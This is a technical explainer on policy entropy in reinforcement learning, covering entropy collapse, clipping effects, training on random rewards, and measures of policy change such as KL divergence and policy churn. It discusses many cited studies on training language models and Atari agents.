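The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state, which a neural network doesn't have. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, gives the version for many states, in which the value of every state tends to its optimum. Even then, entropy can stay above zero when two actions are equally good. If they start with equal probabilities, they receive identical updates and end at one half each.

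A policy can also become nearly certain of the wrong action early in training. In one example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. At first the second-best action's probability grows faster than the best one's, because the size of each update depends on the action's current probability. If one follows their update rule from this start, the second-best action passes 99%, with entropy below 0.1 nats, before the best one begins to catch up.

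Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, which keeps the policy from becoming fully certain. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) train agents to maximize the expected sum of r + αH(s), where the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. Shifting probability to a neglected action lowers expected reward by a limited amount per unit of probability, but the entropy gained per unit grows without limit as that action's probability approaches zero. With finite values, the best policy therefore gives every action some probability. For a single choice, these probabilities are proportional to e^(r(a)/α). Mei and colleagues proved that training with a bonus converges to a softmax policy of this kind, and converges faster than training without one.

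A softmax over values is therefore the right description of this kind of agent, provided that α is known. With a gap of 0.1, the better action has a probability of 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 0.1 and 99.995% at α = 0.01. As Haarnoja and colleagues note, dividing the rewards by α has the same effect as setting the temperature to α. A probability of 73% thus gives the size of the gap relative to α, and an engineer who does not know α cannot tell how much the choice matters.

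### Low entropy as a sign of importance

Some researchers use entropy to find the states where the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to trust a robot by showing them its behaviour in a few revealing situations. A small change of speed or direction hardly matters on an empty motorway, but slowing down is the only acceptable action when the car in front brakes hard. They proposed defining a critical state either as one where the policy's entropy is below a threshold or as one where the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold.

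Which states the entropy definition marks as critical depends on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues point out that maximizing return alone may produce a nearly deterministic policy, which would make every state critical. They therefore trained with Soft Actor-Critic, whose bonus encourages random behaviour where it barely reduces return. They still found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can use quirks of the environment to raise its entropy. For example, if the environment caps actions at a limit, the policy can vary its output beyond that limit without changing what the robot does.

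### High entropy as a sign of a fork

Research on language models has mostly done the opposite, treating high entropy as a sign that a choice is important. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them. The latter figure is close to the entropy of an even choice between two options. Average entropy was highest for words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", and lowest for word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forks because different lines of reasoning seem to branch off there.

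*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another Qwen model. Entropy was higher on average at logical connectives, in sentences where the model checks its own work, and in sentences unlike anything the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

Wang, Yu and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, separately for the forks and for all other tokens. Sharpening hurt accuracy more at the forks. Flattening worked much better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. Part of this result follows from the low entropy of the other tokens, since sharpening barely changes a distribution with an entropy of 0.01 nats, and flattening it mostly lets in mistakes.

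Their training experiment is more informative. When only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contributed to the updates, Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than when all tokens did. The 8B model scored about the same in both cases, and training on only the other 80% gave markedly worse results. Most of the benefit of training evidently comes from updates at high-entropy tokens, although this doesn't show that those tokens are choices between different lines of reasoning.

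Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the branching directly. They generated one solution to each problem in a standard set, then cut it at five positions where the jump in entropy was in the top tenth and five where it was in the bottom tenth. The model wrote 16 new continuations from each cut. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. The continuations also differed more from one another after large jumps (0.287 compared with 0.216 on an edit-distance scale).

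This is decent evidence that entropy jumps tend to mark branching points, but the contrast is modest. Sixteen continuations gave about ten different answers after a large jump and seven or eight after a small one. A position in the middle of an uncertain stretch also counts as a small jump, which may have blurred the difference. The timing of the cut may also matter, since an early cut leaves more reasoning to redo.

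#### Most high-entropy tokens do not choose a plan

High entropy at a token is weak evidence that the model is choosing a strategy there. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", without using entropy. They collected three- to five-word phrases from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most of the tokens in these phrases were among the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase. Many of the others only varied the wording or a calculation.

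Developers who use entropy to find forks have the same problem. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches at high-entropy tokens, needs a list of exceptions for spaces, brackets and formatting commands, because branching there rarely gives a meaningful alternative. Forks can also have low entropy. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), 20.8% of the steps identified as forks in an agent's work had entropy no higher than the average for the same run.

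Entropy also doesn't reliably identify the parts of a solution that the answer needs. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which six models had to answer from a shortened version of their own reasoning. Keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest entropy gave no reliable advantage over keeping random ones. For one model on AIME 2025, at the stronger levels of compression, random sentences preserved 78 to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89% for high-entropy sentences and 40 to 79% for low-entropy ones. Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help in mathematics, apparently because many of them are digits, which can be easy to predict but still essential to the answer.

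### The top-two margin as a replacement

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replace entropy with the margin. They argue that a distribution with one clear favourite and many rare alternatives can have high entropy, although the next token is hardly in doubt. In 4,000 artificial distributions, most of those with a margin between 0.3 and 0.4 had entropies ranging from 1.5 to 4.8 nats.

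The method changes how GRPO distributes an answer's advantage among its tokens. A token with a margin of 0.9 or more counts as settled, one with a margin of 0.3 or less counts as a close call, and those in between get a partial score. When the answer's advantage is positive, close calls receive up to four times the weight of settled tokens. When it is negative, close calls receive as little as a quarter of that weight. For three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 in a successful answer, the shares are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the usual advantage.

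Average accuracy on six sets of competition problems rose from 29.4% to 36.0% for a small MiniCPM model, with gains in all five runs. A Qwen model improved from 23.0% to 27.8% over three runs. But the trained models also wrote answers two to three times as long, and the experiments cannot separate the gain in accuracy from the increase in length. Liu and colleagues compared their method only with plain GRPO and do not claim that using the margin to find forks works better than using entropy.

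Entropy doesn't reliably show whether a second token is nearly as likely as the top one, but this matters less if the model samples its tokens. If one token has probability 0.6 and 400 others have probability 0.001 each, the model picks something other than the top token 40% of the time, and some of those choices may change the rest of the answer.

### Certainty and being right

Low entropy is evidence that a choice is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test, whether a model gives its correct answers higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. They computed the average log-probability per token for both groups, before and after training a Qwen mathematics model with GRPO.

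Before training, correct answers generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After training, the probabilities of both had risen and the difference between them had narrowed. Jin and colleagues also trained versions with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient, which pushes entropy down, worsened the overconfidence and the narrowing, while the positive ones reduced both. Both effects were stronger in versions whose entropy collapsed more.

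The rise in probability is nearly the same finding as the fall in entropy, because entropy is the average negative log-probability of a sampled token. The narrower difference between the two groups is more useful, although it may arise partly because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, which leaves the groups less room to differ as they approach it. Either way, low entropy late in training is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the same entropy was at the start.

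The sequence of entropy readings can be more useful than their average. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *EDIS* that the average entropies of right and wrong answers largely overlap, but that wrong answers contain 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden rises in entropy. Weighting votes among 16 answers from a small Qwen model by a score based on these rises gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% when weighting by average entropy. The score adds up the rises without dividing by answer length, so part of its success may come from favouring short answers.

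### What the choice rests on

Entropy does not show what information a choice depends on, even when it correctly marks the choice as open. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares output entropy with attention entropy, a measure of how widely a language model spreads its attention over the earlier text. At many discourse and planning words, the next token is uncertain but attention is concentrated on a small part of the text. At some mathematical operations, the next token is predictable but attention is spread widely. An engineer therefore can't tell from output entropy whether a choice draws on one earlier phrase or the whole text, or which phrase it was.

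Suppose a model about to begin a proof gives "induction" a probability of 0.55 and "contradiction" 0.45. The entropy of 0.69 nats shows that the choice is open, and the two probabilities show that induction is slightly more likely. To find out why, an engineer could reword the problem or alter an earlier step and see whether the difference changes.

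## Why entropy rises and falls during training

When people train language models by reinforcement learning, policy entropy usually drops steeply at the start and then creeps towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. Sometimes this roughly reflects the model settling on a way to do the task, but entropy can follow the same curve when the rewards are random.

### How one update changes entropy

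Language models and most other policies compute their probabilities with a softmax over logits. If an update changes the logit of each action a by a small amount Δz(a), the entropy in that state changes by approximately

ΔH(s) ≈ −Cov( ln π(a|s), Δz(a) )

The covariance runs over the available actions, weighted by their current probabilities. It is positive when the update raises the logits of likely actions more than those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine this formula with the policy-gradient rule from the previous section, Δz(a) = η π(a|s) A(s, a). What matters is therefore how an action's probability goes together with its advantage:

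| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely action** | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| **Unlikely action** | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The leaning pole from the first section provides a check on the formula. The policy pushes right with probability 0.8, and the advantages are +2 for right and −8 for left. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the logit for right rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 and the logit for left falls by 0.16. The formula predicts an entropy change of −0.071 nats. Recomputing the softmax gives almost the same change, from 0.500 to 0.429 nats. If pushing left were the better action by the same margin, entropy would rise by about 0.07 nats.

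An agent that starts out favouring a bad action should therefore become less certain before it becomes more certain. In the three-action example from the previous section, the policy starts with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action, so the covariance is negative at first and entropy rises. In pretrained language models, by contrast, the more likely answers tend to be the better ones, so ordinary training mostly lowers their entropy from the first step.

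The formula assumes a separate logit for every action in every state. In a neural network, an update for one token also changes the logits for others, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that accounts for the overlap between their gradients. The simple version still works well in practice. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large at first and then smaller. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compares predicted and measured changes in entropy across 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The prediction had the right sign for 42 pairs, and its median error in size was 12.7%.

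A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. They proposed two methods that target these high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes the policy for changing its probabilities at the tokens with the highest covariance. The methods act on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 tokens, yet they change the whole entropy curve. A large change in the logged average entropy may therefore come from a few tokens in a batch of millions.

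The covariance formula is good evidence about the mechanism, but it contains only probabilities and advantages, so it cannot distinguish the colour agent from the position agent in the two-door example.

### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found a surprisingly regular relation between entropy H and accuracy R on held-out problems:

R = −a e^H + b

The coefficients a and b are fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy would reach its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 34% at 0.6 nats, 43% at 0.3 nats and 50% at zero.

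Cui and colleagues based their main fits on 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, and over 90% of each had occurred by step 800. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms, including GRPO, gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

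Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward, but the fit shows only that entropy and accuracy change together. In each of these runs, entropy falls and accuracy rises quickly before both level off, and a curve with two free coefficients can link many pairs of quantities that behave this way. The early predictions are more impressive and could save an engineer from paying for a run that is about to stall, but they still don't show that losing entropy raises accuracy. Cui and colleagues also doubt that the law is universal, since other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with data from other policies.

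### Clipping moves entropy even when rewards are random

In PPO and GRPO, the clipping rule also affects entropy, independently of which answers are good. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse the two halves of this rule separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. At the usual setting of 0.2, the rule sets an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio for tokens with a positive advantage and a lower limit of 0.8 for tokens with a negative advantage.

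If the most likely token has a probability of 0.95, it can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.95 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore pushes entropy down, because it holds back increases in the probability of rare tokens that would have raised entropy. The lower limit pushes entropy up, because it mostly holds back rare tokens that are becoming even rarer, which would have lowered entropy.

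Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy after a single update, assuming that one token dominates in each state. This is often true of language models. In a small Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of states before training and in 92% after 360 steps.

The cleanest test is to decide each reward by a coin flip, so that the advantages are unrelated to the actions and the covariance is zero on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the covariance formula then predicts no change in entropy. Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on random rewards with both limits set at 0.2, and its entropy fell because the upper limit had a larger effect than the lower one. Entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo models, but it stayed roughly constant in a network with untrained weights, which spreads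 its probability almost evenly and so has no dominant tokens.

They then tested the mechanism with real rewards. After one shared update, they copied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and its full optimizer state, and gave the copies the same second update with different clipping. Switching on the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and switching on the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are small, but a run contains hundreds or thousands of updates. Because only the clipping differed, the result is strong evidence that clipping causes part of the fall in entropy.

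Entropy can change even without clipping. Chen and colleagues worked out the next term of the approximation for random rewards. With two actions, entropy tends to fall if the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82, and to rise if the probability is higher. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it.

The number format can also determine whether entropy rises or falls. Training software commonly rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues show that this rounding makes the probability ratios slightly too large on average, so tokens hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. Both errors push entropy down. On a set of tool-use tasks, entropy collapsed even with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper limit to 0.28 to preserve entropy.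 Entropy rose quickly after they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format.

So a fall in entropy need not mean that the agent has learned anything about the task. To estimate how much of the fall comes from the task, an engineer could train a copy of the model with the same settings on random rewards and compare the two entropy curves. The comparison is rough, because the two models drift apart and clipping then acts on different probabilities, but it would at least show whether entropy fell more than it does from clipping alone.

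### Why random rewards sometimes raise accuracy

Accuracy may not reveal that an agent has learned nothing, because it can rise even when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards and improved its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped.

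Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can amplify the model's existing habits. Their main example is Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to give it better answers. On this view, the random rewards contribute nothing to the gain.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that as a contaminated model trained on spurious rewards, the answers became more predictable to it and the questions less predictable. That would fit a model retrieving stored answers.

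Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is complete. The upper limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and they calculate that the ordinary update contributes at least 17 times as much. Accuracy often improved with clipping off and could decline with it on. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family, in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

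Their explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of G answers to a question are correct, they calculate that random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an expected n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are, but it is also 3 when only 4 are. Correct rewards would have given the correct answers the same amount of total advantage, so random rewards leave them with none on average. The calculation helps to explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it should go up.

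*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what the model could nearly do before training. It compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, when it had begun to train on more selective data. Both versions were trained 16 times each on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both, the difference must come from the models themselves. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were synthetic.

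In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompt consisted only of random tokens, no run got above 23%. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out useful behaviour, which training could then strengthen by luck. The results of the best runs call for some caution, though, because one run in the first experiment went from 13.5% to 80% while the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, so the selection uses information that the rewards lacked.

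The size of the effect is also in doubt. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, accuracy stays flat with two simpler algorithms, while PPO and GRPO can raise or lower it considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that such studies measure improvement from starting scores that are too low, and that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. *Mirage or Method* finds that such surprising results depend on whether the pretrained model can already solve the task within several attempts.

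*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Several of the explanations could be true at once. In all of them, the improvement comes from something the model had before training, as it must when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. A run can therefore show falling entropy and rising accuracy together, the usual signs of successful learning, even when the model has learned no mathematics from the reward.

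### Which uncertainty has gone

Entropy also falls for quite different reasons when the rewards are correct. Yu and colleagues separate these reasons by splitting the entropy of complete answers to a question. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct. Then

H(answers) = H(correct or wrong) + p H(answers | correct) + (1 − p) H(answers | wrong)

The first term is uncertainty about the outcome. The second and third are diversity among correct answers and diversity among wrong ones, each weighted by how often such answers occur. The equation is exact if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

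Suppose an agent has eight equally likely solutions to a problem, four correct and four wrong. Its entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. After training, only four solutions remain, again equally likely, and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The agent may have kept the four correct solutions, two of each kind, or the four wrong ones:

| Solutions | Outcome | Among correct | Among wrong | Total entropy | Accuracy |
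|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 50% |
| Four correct | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Two of each | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 50% |
| Four wrong | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0% |

A dashboard that showed only the total would report the same fall of 0.69 nats in each case.

Correct answers can also differ in two ways, in wording and in method. Suppose two of the four correct solutions use algebra and two use geometry. If training halves the number of solutions again, the agent may keep one of each and lose only alternative wordings, or it may keep both algebraic solutions and lose the geometric method. Entropy falls from ln 4 to ln 2 in both cases.

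The entropy in a training log is usually an average per token. It has no outcome term, so it is a weighted average of the token entropy in correct and wrong answers. If wrong answers average 0.3 nats per token and correct ones 0.2, raising the share of correct answers from 40% to 70% lowers the logged entropy from 0.26 to 0.23, even though the average for each kind of answer stays the same.

#### Six training methods compared

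Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems. They compared GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO, keeping the other settings the same within each model size. The table shows the results on MATH500. Accuracy is for a single answer, while pass@64 estimates the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The last columns compare the diversity of correct strategies with that of the untrained model. This comparison relies on an automatic grouping of solutions, which people audited.

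| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | pass@64, 3B | pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 36.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 77.2% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 72.8% | 93.2% | – | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 68.6% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 92.3% |
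| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 73.2% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 71.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% |

(The 7B figures for Clip-Cov come from a checkpoint before that run broke down.)

Ranking the methods by entropy gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and had the highest average accuracy over five sets of problems. At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each method ran only once and some of the test sets are tiny. Solving one more AIME problem raises a method's five-set average by 0.7 points, and the averages are so close that noise alone could change their order.

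GTPO is the more convincing case. Its entropy was close to zero within the first quarter of training, but it still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, within three points of plain GRPO at both sizes. A model with almost no entropy left can evidently be about as accurate as one with more. The collapse did have a drawback that single-answer accuracy doesn't measure, since GTPO had the lowest pass@64 in the table and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Methods that kept more strategies generally solved more problems in 64 attempts, although Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory because there were only five or six methods per size.

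Wrong answers also had higher token entropy than correct ones. Since hard questions produce both more errors and more uncertainty, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The difference remained in all 12 trained models and was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models.

#### How this fits with the fitted law

These results don't necessarily contradict the law of Cui and colleagues, in which accuracy is a function of entropy. The law describes how one model's accuracy changes with its entropy during ordinary training. Yu and colleagues compare models trained with different methods designed to change the course of entropy, and a and b may change under those methods.

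The experiments behind the law also support this. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. On the original curve, higher entropy corresponds to lower accuracy, yet the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. Cui and colleagues report seeing no relationship between entropy and performance when they set the entropy themselves. Entropy can therefore be used to estimate performance in a familiar training setup, but lowering it directly will not improve performance.

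When Park and colleagues varied entropy by training a small model with 15 combinations of clipping limits, entropy was still strongly associated with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. It had no clear association with the average accuracy of those attempts. Together with the GTPO results, this suggests that entropy is a better indicator of how widely a model searches than of how good its typical answer is.

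### Keeping entropy between collapse and explosion

Entropy is worth watching because a model whose entropy has collapsed may stop learning. If all the answers in a group are alike, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, as in the UNIPO example. The model also has little chance to be rewarded for a correct solution that it almost never writes.

Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics, then continuing from the best checkpoint on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates software tools. They also trained in the opposite order. The model learned the second task poorly with GRPO, which removed nearly 90% of the entropy in their runs, and much better with methods that preserved entropy. The results are averages over three seeds and hold in both orders, which is good reason to treat entropy as a measure of how much a model can still learn.

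They also report that the entropy accumulated over a whole run correlates with test accuracy, and that a drop confined to the last few steps hardly matters. This is less persuasive because accumulated entropy grows with every step, so later checkpoints will have more of it, and they will usually be more accurate as well. The correlation was also weaker in mathematics than on AppWorld, possibly because the Qwen-3 models had already been trained heavily on mathematics.

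The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, but its strength is hard to set. When Cui and colleagues tried one with GRPO-style training, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable without improving accuracy over the other methods, and 0.01 made entropy explode. This is a particular danger for language models because the bonus applies at every token, including the many places where only one continuation makes sense. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, small probabilities on the unsuitable ones add up, and the model starts to produce nonsense.

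Loosening or removing clipping can have a similar result. DAPO's raised upper clipping limit, meant to prevent entropy collapse, let entropy rise uncontrollably in some of the AppWorld runs. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards and no clipping, the distilled Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

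Petrenko and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the pressure during training, and they propose two methods for this, ADAPO and REPO. ADAPO compares entropy with its level in the first iteration. If entropy is lower, ADAPO raises the upper clipping limit by 5%, to at most 0.32. If it is higher, ADAPO reduces the limit by 5%, to no less than 0.2. REPO changes the advantages so that training favours rare actions more or less, as needed. Both kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they were built on. However, the best result on AppWorld came from RLOO, a simpler algorithm that collects fresh data for every update. It used the more precise number format but had no explicit entropy control.

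Nobody has established what level of entropy to aim for. The first iteration's entropy is a convenient target, but if much of it comes from mistakes, it should fall somewhat in a good run. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent trained with Clip-Cov after several other attempts to control entropy had failed. The agent's entropy settled into a band and declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on the simpler questions improved as the band narrowed. To find out whether such a decline removes errors or useful alternatives, an engineer would have to log the entropy of correct and wrong answers separately and look at the strategies in the correct ones.

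## How often the agent's chosen actions change between updates

Entropy does not depend on which action is more probable, so it can stay the same while an agent reverses its choice. To detect the reversal, an engineer has to compare the old and new policies state by state. RLInspect includes two such comparisons and presents them as insight into how stable the agent's decisions are.

### Four measures that can disagree

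Let π be the policy before an update and π′ the policy after it. Researchers mostly use four measures of the change in a state:

- The greedy switch is 1 if the greedy action has changed and 0 if it has not. Its average over many states is the share of states with a new greedy action.
- Total variation distance, ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. It runs from 0 to 1.
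- KL divergence, Σ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ), has no upper limit, and exchanging the two policies gives a different result.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two policies from the midpoint between them. It treats both policies alike and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69.

Here are three possible updates to an agent with two actions:

| Update | Greedy switch | Total variation | KL | Jensen-Shannon |
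|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values 1.00 and 0.99 become 0.995 and 1.000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.00003 | 0.000007 |
| Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0035 |

In the first row, the last three figures are for a softmax over the values. An agent that always takes the greedy action has switched actions, but one that samples from the softmax behaves almost exactly as before. In the second row, the agent picks its less likely action four times as often, but the greedy switch does not show this. The third row shows how sensitive KL divergence is to rare actions. Total variation is only a thirtieth of its value in the second row, while KL divergence is more than a third of its value there.

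The softmax figures also depend on the temperature. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) proves that if two sets of action values differ by at most d, the KL divergence between their softmax policies at temperature α is at most 2d/α. The paper uses this bound to make separate training runs end in similar behaviour, but the proof also applies to one agent before and after an update. A developer can therefore make the divergence arbitrarily small by raising the temperature, even if the value estimates remain just as unstable.

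People who train with PPO or GRPO mostly see policy change reported as KL divergence averaged over a batch. By Pinsker's inequality, an average of 0.01 nats means that at most about 7% of the probability has moved between actions, on average across states. The same 0.01 could come from a small change in every state or from a change of one nat in 1% of states and none in the rest.

The logged figure is often estimated from the sampled actions alone. A common formula is ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language models and warns that it may not capture the whole distribution. For the third row of the table, the formula gives 0.00005 for the common action and 8.2 for the rare one, so a batch without the rare action shows almost no change.

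RLInspect compares lists of chosen actions using the Jaccard distance. The usual form of this distance for lists of zeros and ones ignores positions where both lists have a zero. Suppose a cart-pole agent pushes right in two of ten states before an update and in only one of those two afterwards. The share of states where the action changed is 0.1, but the Jaccard distance is 0.5 if 1 stands for right and 0.11 if 1 stands for left.

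### Which states to measure

All these measures average over a set of states, and the choice of states can change the result considerably. Kalra and colleagues use a preset list. Hussing and colleagues use the states that the trained policies visit, and point out that two algorithms may then be measured on different states.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, measure change only in states outside the training batch, where any change is a side effect of the update. They point out that PPO can stay within its clipping limit on the current batch while exceeding it in other states, including ones it trained on earlier. A KL divergence computed on the training batch doesn't measure the change in those other states.

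Frequently visited states can also distort the average. In Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, the chosen actions changed far more in the opening states than in others. Every episode began with the paddle in the centre, so training updated those states most often. When the paddle started at random positions, this large difference disappeared.

### Policy churn in Atari games

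The Catch result comes from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which gave the rapid switching of greedy actions the name "policy churn". Schaul and colleagues trained two value-based agents, DoubleDQN (a close relative of DQN) and a version of R2D2 (a larger agent with a memory), on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. Such agents keep an older copy of their network, called the target network, for computing learning targets. When the copy was exactly one update old, they compared the greedy actions of the two networks on states from the replay memory.

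A single update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, and answers ranged from one to a million.

A full DQN run has about 10 million updates, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states at each update late in training, when the score had stopped changing and play was arguably optimal.

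For R2D2, the share of states where the chosen action differed from an earlier policy's rose quickly over the first updates and then levelled off, generally at 20 to 60%. It was usually not much larger after 100 updates than after 20. This suggests that many of the switches go back and forth within a limited set of states.

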